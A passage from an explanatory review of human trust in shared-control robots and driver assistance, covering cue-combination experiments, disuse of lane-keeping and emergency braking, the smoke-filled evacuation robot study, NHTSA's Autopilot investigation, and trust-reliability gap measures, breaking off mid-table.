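People can produce the same average weight by switching between cues instead of combining them. Someone who follows a robot completely on four attempts out of five and ignores it on the fifth also gives it an average weight of 0.8. With the errors of 1 and 2 cm from the table, switching would give an overall error of 1.26 cm instead of 0.89 cm. Gibo and colleagues concluded that people mostly combined the cues, because their hands tended to end up between the two positions.

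Participants who saw the text started to rely on the guidance sooner after it improved. When the guidance got worse, both groups reduced their reliance equally quickly, even though one group was looking at a false label. Seven of the eight people in that group said they thought the text was wrong. This is encouraging, but they had just seen the guidance repeatedly miss the target by several centimetres. An operator who rarely finds out whether the guidance was right might believe a false display for much longer. The experiment also didn't test a correct warning that the guidance had got worse, so it can't show whether such a warning would have made people react faster.

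When the guidance had small errors, people were more accurate with both cues than with either one alone. When it had large errors, they were less accurate than with the dash alone, even though they gave the guidance little weight. Their average weight was too close to the best weight to explain this. The formula predicts a typical error of 1.51 cm at their average weight of 0.29 and 1.49 cm at the best weight, compared with about 1.7 cm for the dash alone. Gibo and colleagues suggest that the effort of overriding the force made people less accurate. Another possible reason is that the weight varied between reaches, which increases error even if the average is right. Variation of about 0.2 would have cancelled the benefit.

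The excess reliance was larger in *Trust in haptic assistance* (Gibo, Mugge and Abbink, 2017), an earlier experiment with ten people. When the view was good, the typical error was 0.79 cm with vision alone and 1.4 cm with guidance alone. The formula gives a best weight of about 0.24 for the guidance, but participants gave it 0.53. At that weight, the predicted error is 0.83 cm, slightly worse than with vision alone, and the guidance did not make participants significantly more accurate. The researchers thought the guidance might have seemed more reliable than it was because it pushed in one clear direction, while the visual cue, six scattered dots, looked uncertain.

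The direction of a guiding force also matters, not just the information it carries. In *Haptic Guidance Needs to Be Intuitive Not Just Informative*, Mugge, Kuling and colleagues (2016) compared forces directed towards a target with forces rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. Both indicated the target's position equally well, but users were more accurate and precise when the force pointed towards the target.

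Both Delft experiments measured how much participants relied on the guidance, not how much they said they trusted it. Gibo and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how reliance relates to trust in the whole system.

### Trust when the robot has more control

In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) measured trust. Twenty-four people steered a robot arm in another room along a wavy path for ten seconds at a time, while tapping a rhythm with the other hand. They watched a virtual model of the arm on a screen and felt no forces from the joystick. The software blended their commands with those of a highly accurate automatic controller, and the researchers set how much weight each received. Participants knew that the weighting might change between rounds, but not what it was.

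When the robot's weight in the shared control rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the average tracking error fell from 2.16 to 0.83 cm. Participants also reported more trust in the robot, on a questionnaire and in answer to a single question, although they had much less control. They found the task less demanding, but measurements of their pupils and tapping showed no clear change in mental load.

The automatic controller was equally accurate in both conditions, and only its share of the control changed. Trust would have stayed the same if it had tracked the robot's own reliability, but it seemed to follow the combined performance instead. Participants saw only the combined motion, and at a weight of 0.2 much of the error on the screen was their own. They may have blamed the robot for it. Pan and colleagues also found that people reported less trust when their tracking was worse, and they caution that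 the ratings may reflect only comfort with a better result.

If this reading is right, blending makes alignment harder because the user can't easily tell the robot's errors from her own. Guiding forces have an advantage here because she can feel which way the robot is steering before she decides whether to follow. The experiment doesn't show that people trust a robot more whenever it has more control. If the controller had been inaccurate, giving it a larger share of control would have made the tracking worse, and trust might well have fallen.

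Users can feel more in control when the robot follows them less exactly. Wang, Sifferman and Gleicher (2023), in *Exploiting Task Tolerances in Mimicry-based Telemanipulation*, had 20 people guide a robot arm with their own hand movements. In one condition, the robot tried to copy every movement exactly. In the other, it could make its own adjustments where the task allowed, such as tilting a pen while keeping the tip in place. With the adjustments, average ratings rose from 4.22 to 5.25 for trust and from 4.08 to 5.52 for feeling in control.

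Again, the result was often better. A robot arm can't reproduce every human movement smoothly, and in the writing task, the robot that copied the user's movements exactly had its pen an average of 9.1 cm from where the user wanted it, compared with 0.6 cm for the other robot. Users gave up control over movements that didn't matter to the task. They might have reacted differently if the robot had moved the pen tip somewhere else.

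### When user and robot pull in different directions

A weighted average makes sense when the user and robot aim for the same point. But suppose a box is straight ahead, and the user steers 10 degrees left to avoid it while the robot steers 10 degrees right. Either plan would avoid the box, but with equal weights the vehicle drives into it, and no other intermediate weight would be right either. *Assistron* (2026) reports a related problem with a robot arm that puts a grape in a drawer. Simple blending could become ineffective when the robot's software generated several possible actions that conflicted with the user's command. More accurate trust would help the user decide whether to insist on her own plan.

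Boulay and colleagues tested force guidance that was sometimes wrong. Participants steered a camera on a robot arm to photograph plants on a farming shelf, with plastic tubes in the way. They tried three kinds of guidance across six scenarios, and in two of these the guidance ignored the tubes. In those two scenarios, the 20 people included in the analysis reported less trust than in three of the other four, and the average guiding force was higher.

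The researchers suggest using this force as a live indicator of how well the user and the guidance are working together. With two of the three guides, the force increased as the user moved away from the suggested path, so a high value meant the user wasn't following it. It is less clearly a sign of distrust, because participants had to leave the path to get round the obstacles, and the force itself may have annoyed them. The link between force and trust also comes from comparing scenarios, so it doesn't show that the force can be used to identify which users distrust the robot.

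How hard it is for a user to move against a guide depends on the guide's design. One of three guides pushed back with the device's maximum force of 12 newtons when the user was only 2 cm off the path. Another let the user move freely within a tube around the path and pushed back only at its edge. The third pulled the camera towards the goal. In one of the scenarios with wrong guidance, people finished faster with this third guide than with no guidance, but they passed closer to the obstacles than with the other two guides.

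Disagreement can also be measured by comparing directions. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) defines it as one minus the average cosine of the angle between the user's and the robot's commands. The result is 0 when the commands always point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Boulay and colleagues tried a similar measure, based on the angle between the guiding force and the user's movement, but its average did not reveal the wrong guidance.

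Users notice such conflicts. Participants in the 12-person study *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) complained that one form of assistance "often resisted their inputs" and that another kept interrupting them because it had predicted the wrong goal. Eight of the 12 ranked the form that resisted them last. Participants in *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) found one method "too aggressive". The paper's own method also overrode some commands, which left 2.7% of runs unfinished. These are comments and preferences from small groups, as is common in this field. Among the studies with more than two participants that Hagenow and colleagues surveyed, the median number of participants was 10.

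Some robots force the user to yield. Kalinowska, Fitzsimons and colleagues (2018), in *Online User Assessment for Minimal Intervention During Task-Based Robotic Assistance*, built one that evaluated the user's push a hundred times a second and cancelled any push that would not help with the task. A user who distrusts this robot can't act on that distrust by pushing harder, so her trust affects only whether she agrees to use it. Kalinowska and colleagues note that people may accept a loss of control, but only for a significant gain in performance.

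A user may give a robot's input less weight than its accuracy deserves because she prefers to do more of the task herself, even if her trust in the robot is exactly right. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot either manually or fully automatically. Automatic operation took them significantly less effort, but their average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

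## What under-trust costs

An under-trusting user turns down a robot's help because she expects it to do worse than it would. In the 100-segment run, suppose she thinks the robot would succeed in only 60% of the 70 good segments, when it would actually succeed in 95%. She succeeds in 80% when she drives by hand, so she drives all 70 herself and loses 10.5 successes on average.

Repeated interventions can do just as much harm. Suppose she lets the robot drive the good segments but takes over in one out of every five. Driving those 14 segments by hand loses only 2.1 successes, but she also changes mode 28 times. If each change is as bad as losing 0.3 successes, the changes add 8.4 to the loss, for a total of 10.5, the same as if she had switched the robot off.

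### More work for the user

A user who declines a robot's help has to do the work the robot would have done. *CoNav Chair* (2025) measured how much of the control came from the user in different modes of driving a powered wheelchair. The user's share averaged 61.2% in manual mode and 14.0% when the chair shared the steering, so manual driving took more than four times as much input.

That effort leaves less attention for other tasks. On the obstacle course, an operator who steers between the boxes herself may overlook an injured person in the camera image. She may also get tired. If a long spell of steering lowers her success rate from 0.80 to 0.70, she loses an average of 0.25 successes, instead of 0.15, on each good segment she steers herself.

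Leaving the assistance on while resisting it is also tiring. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study of people operating robots with both hands, suggests that users who don't notice a shift in control may tense opposing muscles until they adapt. It attributes an early rise in mental workload partly to this. But workload rose in all three groups from the first task to the second, so the change of task may explain much of the increase.

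Low trust doesn't always lead to disuse. People who tried *Assistron* trusted it less than a plain joystick, but found that it was quicker and took less work, and were more willing to use it again.

### The robot and the Plexiglas

Under-trust becomes a safety problem when the user switches off a function that protects her or the robot. In a 2009 paper, Desai and colleagues described a robot that would not drive forward because a sheet of Plexiglas was in the way. The user, who had not seen the Plexiglas, got frustrated, switched to manual control and drove through it.

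The robot was right to stop, but the way looked clear to the user, who had good reason to think the robot was faulty. If the user's trust fell, it fell because of a correct decision, and more decisions like it would have lowered it further. Watching a robot perform well improves trust only if the user can recognise good performance.

Switching to manual control also removed the protection when the user needed it. The user may have only wanted to get past one spot, with no objection to the robot's collision avoidance in general. But in many systems, the quickest way to overrule one decision is to leave the mode that contains all the safeguards.

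This is a single incident, and trust wasn't measured, so frustration alone might explain it. Overruling the robot would have been right if its sensors had detected an obstacle that wasn't there. The user couldn't tell from the robot's behaviour whether the obstacle was real, and didn't know that a second look was worth the time.

Lewis and colleagues report that operators who don't trust an automated system may "creatively disable" it, even when company policy or regulations require them to use it.

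### How often people switch assistance off

The largest field datasets on disuse come from road vehicles. Lane-keeping systems steer a drifting vehicle back into its lane, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent. Both share control with the driver, who can often turn them off.

The British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners in January 2025, and 54% said they turned off at least one of five assistance systems at least some of the time. *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers* (European Transport Safety Council, 2026) reports a survey of over 500 German truck drivers, 59% of whom did not use their systems continuously. In Australia, the insurer AAMI found that one in five drivers had disabled a safety feature.

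In *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025) checked the settings of more than 2,000 cars that owners had brought to dealerships around Washington, DC, for service, rather than relying on what drivers said.

| Source | What it counts | Lane system off | Emergency braking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSC | German truck drivers who switch it off | 56% | 5% |
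| Which? | UK drivers who switch it off at least sometimes | 42% | 34% |
| Cox and colleagues | US cars in which it was off when checked | 13% | 7% |
| AAMI | Australian drivers who have turned it off or down | about 9% | about 3% |

AAMI reports its figures (45% and 16%) as shares of the drivers who had disabled something. The table shows them converted to shares of all drivers.

Much of the variation comes from differences in the questions. A driver who turns lane-keeping off for one narrow street each week counts as a disuser in the British survey, but her car would probably have passed the American check. The same overlap appears in another Australian survey, by the insurer IAG. The polling firm Pureprofile questioned 2,024 drivers online for it in August 2025, according to the trade magazine Paint & Panel. Hines's *New IAG study* reports that 60% of respondents turned assistance off,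 while 57% used it regularly. Such surveys therefore don't show that most assistance is off most of the time.

Drivers also choose which systems to switch off. The German truck drivers were eleven times as likely to disable lane-keeping as emergency braking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, describes an early check of Hondas in *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*. Only a third of the cars had the lane departure warning turned on, but all except one had the forward collision warning on. These drivers don't seem to distrust assistance as a whole.

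Drivers who disable a feature cite annoyance more often than distrust. In the AAMI (2025) survey, 69% of those who had disabled a feature said it was annoying, distracting or too sensitive, 23% said they didn't need it, and 13% said they didn't trust it. The first answer partly overlaps with distrust, because a driver who complains about beeps when nothing is near is also describing an unreliable system. Among the German truck drivers, 53% found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying.

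Design changes can reduce disuse. In *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), IIHS reported that lane systems were on in 87% of the cars it checked, up from 51% eight years earlier. More of the newer systems vibrated instead of beeping, and drivers had to open a menu to turn many of them off. A driver who leaves a system on to avoid searching for the setting still relies on it, even if she doesn't trust it.

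### What switching off gives up

Emergency braking has the clearest benefit. MITRE, which runs a research partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, found that cars with it had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. Some of their drivers would have switched it off. If 7% had, as in the dealership check, and those drivers were otherwise similar to the rest, the system would reduce these crashes by about 53% when on. A driver who turned it off would then be about twice as likely to hit the car in front.

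National estimates are a less reliable measure of disuse. Analysts working for IAG calculated that driver assistance could prevent about 7,850 of Australia's roughly 40,000 serious road casualties a year. Hines notes that this estimate assumes every vehicle has these systems and drivers always use them. Only about 40% of Australian vehicles are likely to have them by 2031, so many of these casualties would involve cars without the systems rather than drivers who had switched them off.

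### Why under-trust can last

A user who doesn't rely on a robot rarely sees it succeed. Suppose her trust is the share of successes among the attempts she remembers, and she remembers 6 successes out of 10, perhaps from an older version of the robot. The new version succeeds 95% of the time, while she succeeds 80% of the time driving by hand. Eleven successes in a row would raise her trust to 17 out of 21, or 0.81, just above her own success rate. But with her trust at 0.60, she drives by hand and sees none of those successes, so her trust doesn't change.

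Over-trust corrects itself more easily than under-trust in this model. If the user remembers 19 successes out of 20, she lets the robot drive. When its reliability falls to 0.5 in poor light, she can expect about 6 failures in the next 12 segments. Her trust then falls to 25 out of 32, or 0.78, and she takes over. This correction happens only if failures are frequent and she notices them.

Interventions also hide evidence of how reliable the robot is. A user who stops a robot arm as it reaches for a wine glass never learns whether the arm would have dropped the glass, and if she believes she prevented an accident, her trust may fall even further. Force guidance hides less of this evidence, because she still feels the robot's steering while she overrides it.

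Even constant use of a protective function gives the user little good evidence of its value. Suppose emergency braking prevents one crash every ten years and brakes unnecessarily once a year. After nine years, the driver may have seen nine mistakes and no successes. If preventing a crash is worth a hundred unnecessary stops, the system does ten times as much good as harm, but her own experience gives her no reason to believe it.

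Some field evidence fits this account. In the IAG study, drivers with high trust were twice as likely to use assistance regularly. Trust may lead to use, use may build trust, or both. Researchers also took 50 people on a supervised drive with six assistance systems. The number who reported no barriers to using them rose from four to nine, though this reflects what people said after the drive rather than what they did later in their own cars. Nearly a third of the German truck drivers had never been briefed on their systems.

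First impressions can also be out of date or come too early. In a later analysis of injury crashes, MITRE found that emergency braking was most effective in the newest cars, from model years 2021 to 2023, so trust that a driver formed in an older car may now be too low. With assistive robots, the improvement often comes from the user. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) tested a home robot that people with paralysis control through muscle signals. By the last day, they completed tasks faster with shared autonomy than when they controlled everything themselves, and their workload was similar. The benefit grew with practice, so someone who gave up after the first attempts would have missed much of it.

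Lewis and colleagues report that people whose trust in automation has fallen take longer to start using it again when the risk is high. Some of this caution is justified, since users should demand more reliability when a robot's failures would be more serious. But the delay also means that disuse may last longest where good assistance would prevent the most harm.

A deliberate trial can break the cycle. If the robot were only 60% reliable, letting it drive 11 segments would mean about 2.2 fewer successes than if the user drove them herself. If it is 95% reliable, she gains 15 successes over every 100 good segments that follow. The trial is worth running on a long course where failures do little harm, but not if the course is nearly over or a failure could injure someone.

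### When refusing help is right

Some assistance doesn't help. Mbanisi and Gennert (2022), in *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots*, asked 15 students to steer a simulated robot through a hall full of moving pedestrians. The students averaged 42 seconds with no assistance and 60 seconds when the only assistance was a joystick that pushed their hand towards the computed course. The times varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant, but there was no sign of a benefit. Eleven of the 15 ranked the joystick forces alone last of six options, and most were confident they could manage without help.

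The researchers did not measure trust, but turning down that guidance was reasonable, since some participants could not tell what the forces were for. They responded much better when the screen also showed the path the software was suggesting, and six ranked this combination first.

Users may lose very little by choosing one form of help over another. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared continuous shared control of a telepresence robot with switching between control modes, and found no clear difference in performance or workload, even when participants had a second task. Those who preferred switching often said it gave them more control. In the home robot study, manual control was sometimes as efficient as shared autonomy when the user was close to the robot and had a good view. Shared autonomy had a larger advantage at a distance and between rooms.

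Low trust in an unproven robot may be correct when failure would be very harmful, even if the robot later proves excellent. After *n* runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the usual 95% upper limit. A user who fails once in 1,000 runs would need to see about 3,000 flawless runs to be confident that the robot was at least as good as she is. Until then, she should try it on tasks where mistakes do little harm.

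Protective functions need a different test because they add to the user's efforts instead of replacing them. Emergency braking can be worth having even if it is much less capable than the driver, as long as it prevents more harm than its false interventions cause. In MITRE's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), cars with emergency braking made up an unusually large share of front-to-rear crashes on curves and wintry roads. The data can't show whether the system was on, but it may be less effective in these conditions. If so, a driver should expect less from it on ice but leave it on, because it can still prevent some crashes.

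The balance changes when a false intervention is dangerous. One driver told Which? that her car made unnecessary steering corrections when she crossed the centre line to get round parked cars, and that once the wheel suddenly spun and the car began to swerve. If lane-keeping does this on a narrow street, she has good reason to switch it off there. That reason doesn't apply on a motorway, where the markings are clear and there are no parked cars to avoid.

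## What over-trust costs

An over-trusting user leaves the whole dark block of the 100-segment run to the robot and loses nine successes. This is misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, but the nine lost successes reflect only her choice of the wrong driver. Over-trust also leads her to watch the robot less, use it in conditions it can't handle, notice its failures late and be badly prepared to take over.

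### From trust to a late takeover

Watching a robot takes effort, and someone who expects no failures has little reason to do it. Complacency means checking a machine less than its failure rate and the possible harm justify. Someone isn't complacent if they glance only once a minute at a robot that almost never fails, in a place where failures do no damage.

Trust can also affect where people use a robot. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, describe a survey of parents about robotic exoskeletons for children with impaired mobility, who were under nine on average. Most parents expected their child to use the device for risky activities such as running, jumping or climbing, and 62% said they would typically or completely trust the child to handle risky situations. An exoskeleton that works well on a flat floor may fail on a climbing frame, so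 a level of trust that suits the floor would be too high on the frame. The survey is only indirect evidence of over-trust, because a parent can expect a child to climb without thinking it safe.

A user who stops watching also loses situation awareness, which is knowing what is around the robot, how that affects the task and what is likely to happen next. An operator who has just steered past five boxes has this knowledge because she needed it to steer. If she has been reading messages instead, she has to work out from the camera image where the robot is, which way it is facing and which box it has just passed. Until then, she may not realise that anything is wrong, or she may grab the joystick and steer into the obstacle the robot was avoiding.

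### How a more reliable robot can leave more failures uncaught

Suppose a robot fails once an hour and its user catches 95% of the failures in time, leaving 0.05 uncaught failures an hour. A newer robot fails a tenth as often, but the user trusts it so much that she catches only 40% of its failures. That leaves 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 uncaught failures an hour, 20% more than with the old robot.

The new robot fails a tenth as often as the old one, but the share of failures that the user misses has risen twelvefold, from 5% to 60%, so more failures go uncaught than before. She would have to catch half of the new robot's failures to bring the rate of uncaught failures back to its old level.

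Greater reliability can reduce safety in this way only if people supervised the old robot very well. If the user had caught 85% of the old robot's failures, they would have missed 0.15 an hour. The new robot fails only 0.1 times an hour, so it would be safer even with nobody watching.

The example also leaves out the time lost to failures that the user catches. She steps in 0.95 times an hour with the old robot and 0.04 times with the new one. If each intervention takes one minute, the new robot is worse overall only if an uncaught failure is worse than losing 91 minutes. An injury is easily worse than that, but bumping into a box probably isn't.

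The catch rates are invented, and factors other than over-trust could lower them. Engineers tend to fix the obvious faults first, so the remaining failures may be harder to notice. Some of the drop in attention may also be sensible, because close watching is a tenth as useful with the new robot. Catching 95% of failures instead of 40% would prevent 0.55 uncaught failures an hour with the old robot but only 0.055 with the new one. If the user thinks the new robot fails once in 100 hours when it actually fails once in 10, she over-trusts it and underestimates the benefit of watching by a factor of ten.

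She could easily make that mistake. If failures occur at random at a rate of 0.1 an hour, she has a 45% chance of an eight-hour shift without one. If she never learns of the failures she misses, she sees only 0.04 an hour, so the robot seems two and a half times as reliable as it is. Over-trust therefore keeps her from seeing some of the failures that would lead her to trust the robot less.

### Wrong turns and rework

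Over-trust can also waste time when nobody is in danger. In the badly lit half of the obstacle course, the robot passes a box on the wrong side four times in ten. Suppose ten boxes remain, the robot travels at half a metre per second, and it has to retrace its path after each wrong turn. An attentive operator who notices each mistake after 5 metres loses 20 seconds per mistake, or 80 seconds in all. An operator who notices only after 30 metres loses two minutes per mistake, or eight minutes in all.

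If driving by hand took 15 seconds longer per box but avoided the wrong turns, it would add two and a half minutes in total. The robot is therefore faster than driving by hand when the operator watches it closely, but much slower when she doesn't.

Rework grows in the same way. If a robot arm starts putting parts in the wrong trays, an operator who inspects every tenth part has to recheck ten parts when she finds the fault, while one who inspects every hundredth has to recheck a hundred.

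Experience with robots doesn't necessarily prevent over-trust. Desai and colleagues describe an expert operator who kept a badly performing robot in full autonomy for more than half of a run.

An operator who leaves a poor robot in control may trust it too much, but the choice of mode alone can't prove it. An expert who catches most of the robot's failures may do better by supervising it than by driving. Someone who is busy with another task, or who expects to drive even worse than the robot, may also leave it in control while knowing exactly how poor it is.

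### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known experiment on over-trust in robots. In an office building, the researchers let people see how well a robot guided them in an ordinary task, then staged an emergency and observed whether they followed the robot.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, mostly college students, who did not know its purpose. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led them to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers completed a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm.

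When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing with two white arms to an exit at the back of the building. The door they had come in through was in another direction, marked with exit signs.

In the main comparison described in Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, all 26 people, 13 in each group, followed the robot, whether it had guided them well or badly. The researchers then made the faults more obvious for another 16 people. In some cases, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In others, it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Volunteers began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it.

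Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Wagner and colleagues later reported that 27 of the 29 who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood beside it, as did all 13 who had not, which is one more person than in Robinette's count.

Whether this was over-trust depends on what else the volunteers could have done. The smoke was in the hallway they had entered through, so going back that way was not clearly safer. A robot that gets lost looking for a meeting room may still be able to find the exits, so following it to the back exit could have been reasonable. Following it towards a blocked, dark room is much harder to defend, but only six people were in that group.

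### Why people on a screen behaved differently

The same researchers had expected a different result because of their experiments in virtual buildings. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, online participants followed a simulated robot to a meeting room, heard that there was a fire and had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, and a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. Of the 56 people whose robot had taken a direct route to the meeting room, 71% followed it, compared with 24% of the 58 whose robot had taken a detour.

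The drop was smaller in other virtual buildings. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of two mazes and choose each time whether to use a robot guide. In one version, participants earned a one-dollar bonus for a quick exit, while in the other they had to imagine an emergency and "survived" only if they got out in time. Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes a later virtual experiment in which the robot led people all the way to the exit.

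| Experiment | Followed after good guidance | Followed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual maze with cash bonus | 83% | 70% |
| Virtual maze as an emergency | 97% | 52% |
| Virtual office | 71% | 24% |
| Later virtual experiment | 75% | 60% |
| Real building, main comparison | 100% | 100% |

After the robot made a mistake, most people abandoned it in the virtual office, about half did in the emergency maze, and fewer did in the other two virtual experiments. The maze figures cover only people who had chosen the robot the first time. The mistake made people less likely to follow the robot in every virtual experiment, but it made no difference in the main comparison in the real building.

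The gap between the two offices is unlikely to be due to chance. If 13 out of 13 people follow a robot, the lower 95% confidence limit on the true share who would do so is about 79%, far above 24%. However, one sample consisted mainly of students and the other of people doing paid online tasks.

Many of the people in the real building may not have known there was another way out. In the survey afterwards, few said they had noticed the exit sign, and most said they had concentrated on the robot. The virtual office showed its exit sign clearly on the screen. Across all versions of the virtual experiment, 126 of the 149 people who didn't follow the robot went to the nearby marked exit. Failure to notice the sign is the explanation with the most direct support, although the researchers did not test it by making the real sign more prominent.

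Stress could also lead people to over-trust a robot. Wagner argues that a real sense of danger triggers fight-or-flight responses that change how people decide, and that simulations may not produce these responses. But the volunteers in the smoke rated the emergency low for realism, and several said they did not feel in immediate danger. They may have followed the robot because they thought it was part of the experiment and expected no harm. Some people may follow a robot out of fear and others because they feel safe.

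A robot may also have more authority when it is in the room. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books in the rubbish when a physically present robot told them to, but not when it gave the instruction by video. But in another group's staged evacuation, which Wagner describes, a real robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it.

Other people's behaviour can also warn someone not to follow a robot, but a person alone with the robot doesn't get that warning. In the later virtual experiment, the share of people who followed a robot that had made no mistake fell from 75% to 45% when a crowd was running the other way. When the robot had also made a mistake, fewer than 12% followed it.

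The volunteers may have thought the detour was irrelevant to the emergency. But most had recognised it as a mistake, and people in the virtual office drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of mistake. In the real building, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but the researchers suspect they inferred this from what they had just done, so their answers don't settle the question.

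### Partial driving automation

*Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) gives self-driving cars as another near-term example of the danger of over-trust. Most automation now on the road is partial. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to supervise it constantly and take over when necessary. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. Its failures can be fatal, and it is one of the most widely used forms of shared control.

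The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated Tesla's Autopilot more than once, including after a Model S collided with a tractor-trailer in May 2016. By the end of that inquiry, Tesla had changed the software so that drivers who ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive. NHTSA closed the case without identifying a defect trend, but said it had not ruled out a defect.

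NHTSA opened a second investigation in August 2021 and extended it in 2022 to examine whether Autopilot made drivers' supervision less effective. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports the results. Investigators analysed 956 reported crashes and set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They sorted the remaining 467 into three groups.

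| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |

These groups roughly match the ways over-trust can cause harm. In the frontal collisions, drivers who were not paying attention responded too late or not at all. In the crashes on slippery roads, some drivers were using the system in conditions for which Tesla did not recommend it. Drivers who had accidentally switched off the automatic steering may have thought the car was still steering itself, an error known as mode confusion.

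In 78 of the crashes, drivers had at least five seconds to react but didn't brake or steer to avoid the hazard, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*. Five seconds is enough warning for a driver who is watching the road. At 108 km/h, a car covers 150 metres in that time, and hard braking on a dry road stops it in about 64 metres. A driver who starts braking after 1.5 seconds therefore stops about 40 metres short of a stationary truck. If the driver needs four seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking, the car hits the truck at about 79 km/h.

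NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers' confidence by doing much of the driving and being easy to switch on, while its controls did too little to keep them attentive. This left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

These figures don't include the distance driven with Autopilot, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate or compare Autopilot with manual driving. Investigators also inferred the drivers' expectations from the crashes and the system's design, without measuring anyone's trust. Still, many drivers had time to avoid a crash and did not respond, which is good evidence that they were supervising the car poorly.

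Such supervision matters much less for failures that a driver notices at once. A driver feels unnecessary braking immediately, but has to be watching the road to notice that the car isn't braking for a truck. When NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into Teslas that slowed suddenly with nothing ahead of them, it cited a low demonstrated hazard.

In December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering all its models with Autopilot. NHTSA says its investigation covered just over two million vehicles. Tesla accepted that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and its remedy was meant to make warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 because of this recall, but at the same time opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

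### Relying on a robot without trusting it

Some apparent over-trust has other causes. In the cash version of the virtual maze, 42 of the 60 people whose robot had failed chose it again, and it performed just as badly the second time. Robinette and colleagues later paid everyone the full bonus, but the examples they had shown participants suggested that people typically earned about 50 cents without a robot and nothing with a bad one. Choosing the robot again therefore seemed likely to lose them money. Yet 20 of the 42 did not say they trusted the robot, and 12 of those 20 mentioned curiosity. An observer who saw only their choices would have called all 42 over-trusting.

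People may also go along with a robot while suspecting that it is dangerous. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot outside a locked student dormitory asked people to let it in. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. Politeness or social pressure seems a better explanation than trust.

With Autopilot, the objection concerns design. NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable and criticised the system meant to keep drivers engaged. A driver whose trust matches Autopilot's actual reliability has a reason to watch the road, but she may still find it hard to keep watching for hours with almost nothing to do. If the car doesn't respond quickly when her attention lapses, she may miss the one moment when she has to act.

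Over-trust is still a problem despite this objection. A driver who switches on automatic steering on a wet road and relaxes has probably overestimated the steering, and better monitoring by the car would only limit the consequences. But the remedy depends on the cause. An evacuee who follows a robot because she hasn't seen another exit needs a more visible exit sign, since lowering her trust in the robot without showing her that exit could leave her in the smoke.

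## Measuring whether trust matches performance

NHTSA's investigators had to infer from drivers' crashes what the drivers had expected of Autopilot, because nobody had measured their trust. To find out whether a user trusts a robot too much, a researcher needs records of the user's trust and the robot's reliability over the same period of the task, and a way to compare the two.

### Over-trust and under-trust totals

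Suppose both records use a scale from 0 to 100. The signed gap at any moment is

gap = trust − reliability.

A positive gap means over-trust and a negative gap means under-trust. The mean gap over a run can hide large errors because positive and negative gaps cancel out. If a user's trust is 30 points too high for the first five minutes of a ten-minute run and 30 points too low for the last five, her mean gap is zero, the same as that of a user whose trust was exactly right throughout.

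Adding up the positive and negative gaps separately avoids this problem. The over-trust total is the sum of the positive gaps, each multiplied by how long it lasted. The under-trust total is the same sum for the negative gaps, ignoring the minus sign. This user has an over-trust total of 30 × 5 = 150 point-minutes and an under-trust total of 150 point-minutes. Adding the two totals and dividing by ten minutes gives the average size of her error, 30 points.

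The table shows these measures for the four imaginary operators on the obstacle course, where the robot's reliability fell from 90 to 60 halfway through. The totals are divided by the length of the run.

| Operator | Mean gap | Over-trust | Under-trust | Fall in trust when reliability fell by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
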